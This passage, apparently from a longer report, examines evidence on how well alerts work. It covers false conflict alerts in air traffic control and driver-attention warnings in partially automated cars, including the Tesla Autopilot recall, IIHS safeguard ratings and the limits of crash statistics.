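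The crash shows how an alert can come too late, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often better alerts would prevent damage. Accident investigations also overrepresent failures, because when an alert sounds late and the operator still brakes in time, there is usually no crash to investigate.

### False alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic control provides evidence on how professionals respond to frequent false alerts. Controllers' software alerts them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close.

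In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed records of 495 conflict alerts from US control centres. They classified 45% as false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these controllers ignored true alerts more often or responded to them more slowly.

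Controllers may therefore have sensibly ignored those extra alerts because they were false. The result contrasts with the laboratory experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, in which a similar share of false alerts made students much slower to respond to true ones. Controllers have far more training than the students, and their displays show them why two aircraft triggered an alert. They also weren't waiting for the software to find conflicts, since they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

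These early course changes also suggest that many true alerts were unnecessary. A predictive system might have withheld some of them, but the study provides no evidence that controllers would then have responded better to the rest.

Centres differ in traffic and staff as well as in false alerts, so comparing them can't rule out a small loss of compliance. If a controller misses an alert, the aircraft's pilots may still prevent a collision, because they can look out for other traffic and often have a separate collision-warning system on board. A drone in RESCHU has no such backup, so the same rate of missed alerts could cause much more damage.

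### Driver-attention alerts in production cars

Many production cars can steer and keep their distance from other traffic, but still need the driver to watch the road. Some check the driver's attention by detecting small forces on the steering wheel, while others use a camera to track the driver's head or eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car typically shows a message and then adds sounds or vibrations. European Union vehicle safety rules require all new cars, including those without partial automation, to have a distraction warning from July 2026.

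In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars after the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) raised concerns that Autopilot didn't do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla updated the software with more prominent alerts and additional checks. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The agency then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because updated cars had also crashed.

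Crashes after the update show that the alerts didn't prevent every accident, but not whether they prevented some. To find out, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates per mile driven with Autopilot before and after the update. Even then, changes in who used the system and on which roads could affect the result.

Other manufacturers' safeguards were also weak by the standards of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In March 2024, it rated 14 partial automation systems on how well they kept drivers engaged and prevented misuse. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The ratings are based on the safeguards' design, so they don't show how many crashes each system prevents.

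Alerts can also change what drivers do without making them more attentive. In another 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla for about a month and received thousands of attention warnings. They learned to respond quickly, often by nudging the steering wheel, so fewer warnings escalated. But as they got used to the system, they became more likely to look away, do something else or take both hands off the wheel around the time of a warning. A manufacturer that counted only escalated warnings would have concluded that attention was improving.

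Even a real improvement in attention wouldn't show how many crashes the alerts prevented. A long glance away usually does no harm, because nothing dangerous happens during it. If alerts mainly prevented glances away on empty, straight roads, they could greatly reduce inattention but hardly affect crashes. They could also prevent many crashes by stopping a few very long glances in heavy traffic, without changing average inattention much.

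Crashes are also too rare for small studies to measure. The 14 Tesla drivers covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot. If a car crashed once every 500,000 miles, we would expect about 0.02 crashes over that distance. Insurance data cover far more driving, and in 2024 the IIHS and its partner organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported no convincing evidence that partial automation reduces crashes. But that finding covers the combined effect of automation and alerts. Good alerts might prevent crashes that the automation would otherwise cause, or they might have little effect. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar cars with the same automation but different attention alerts.
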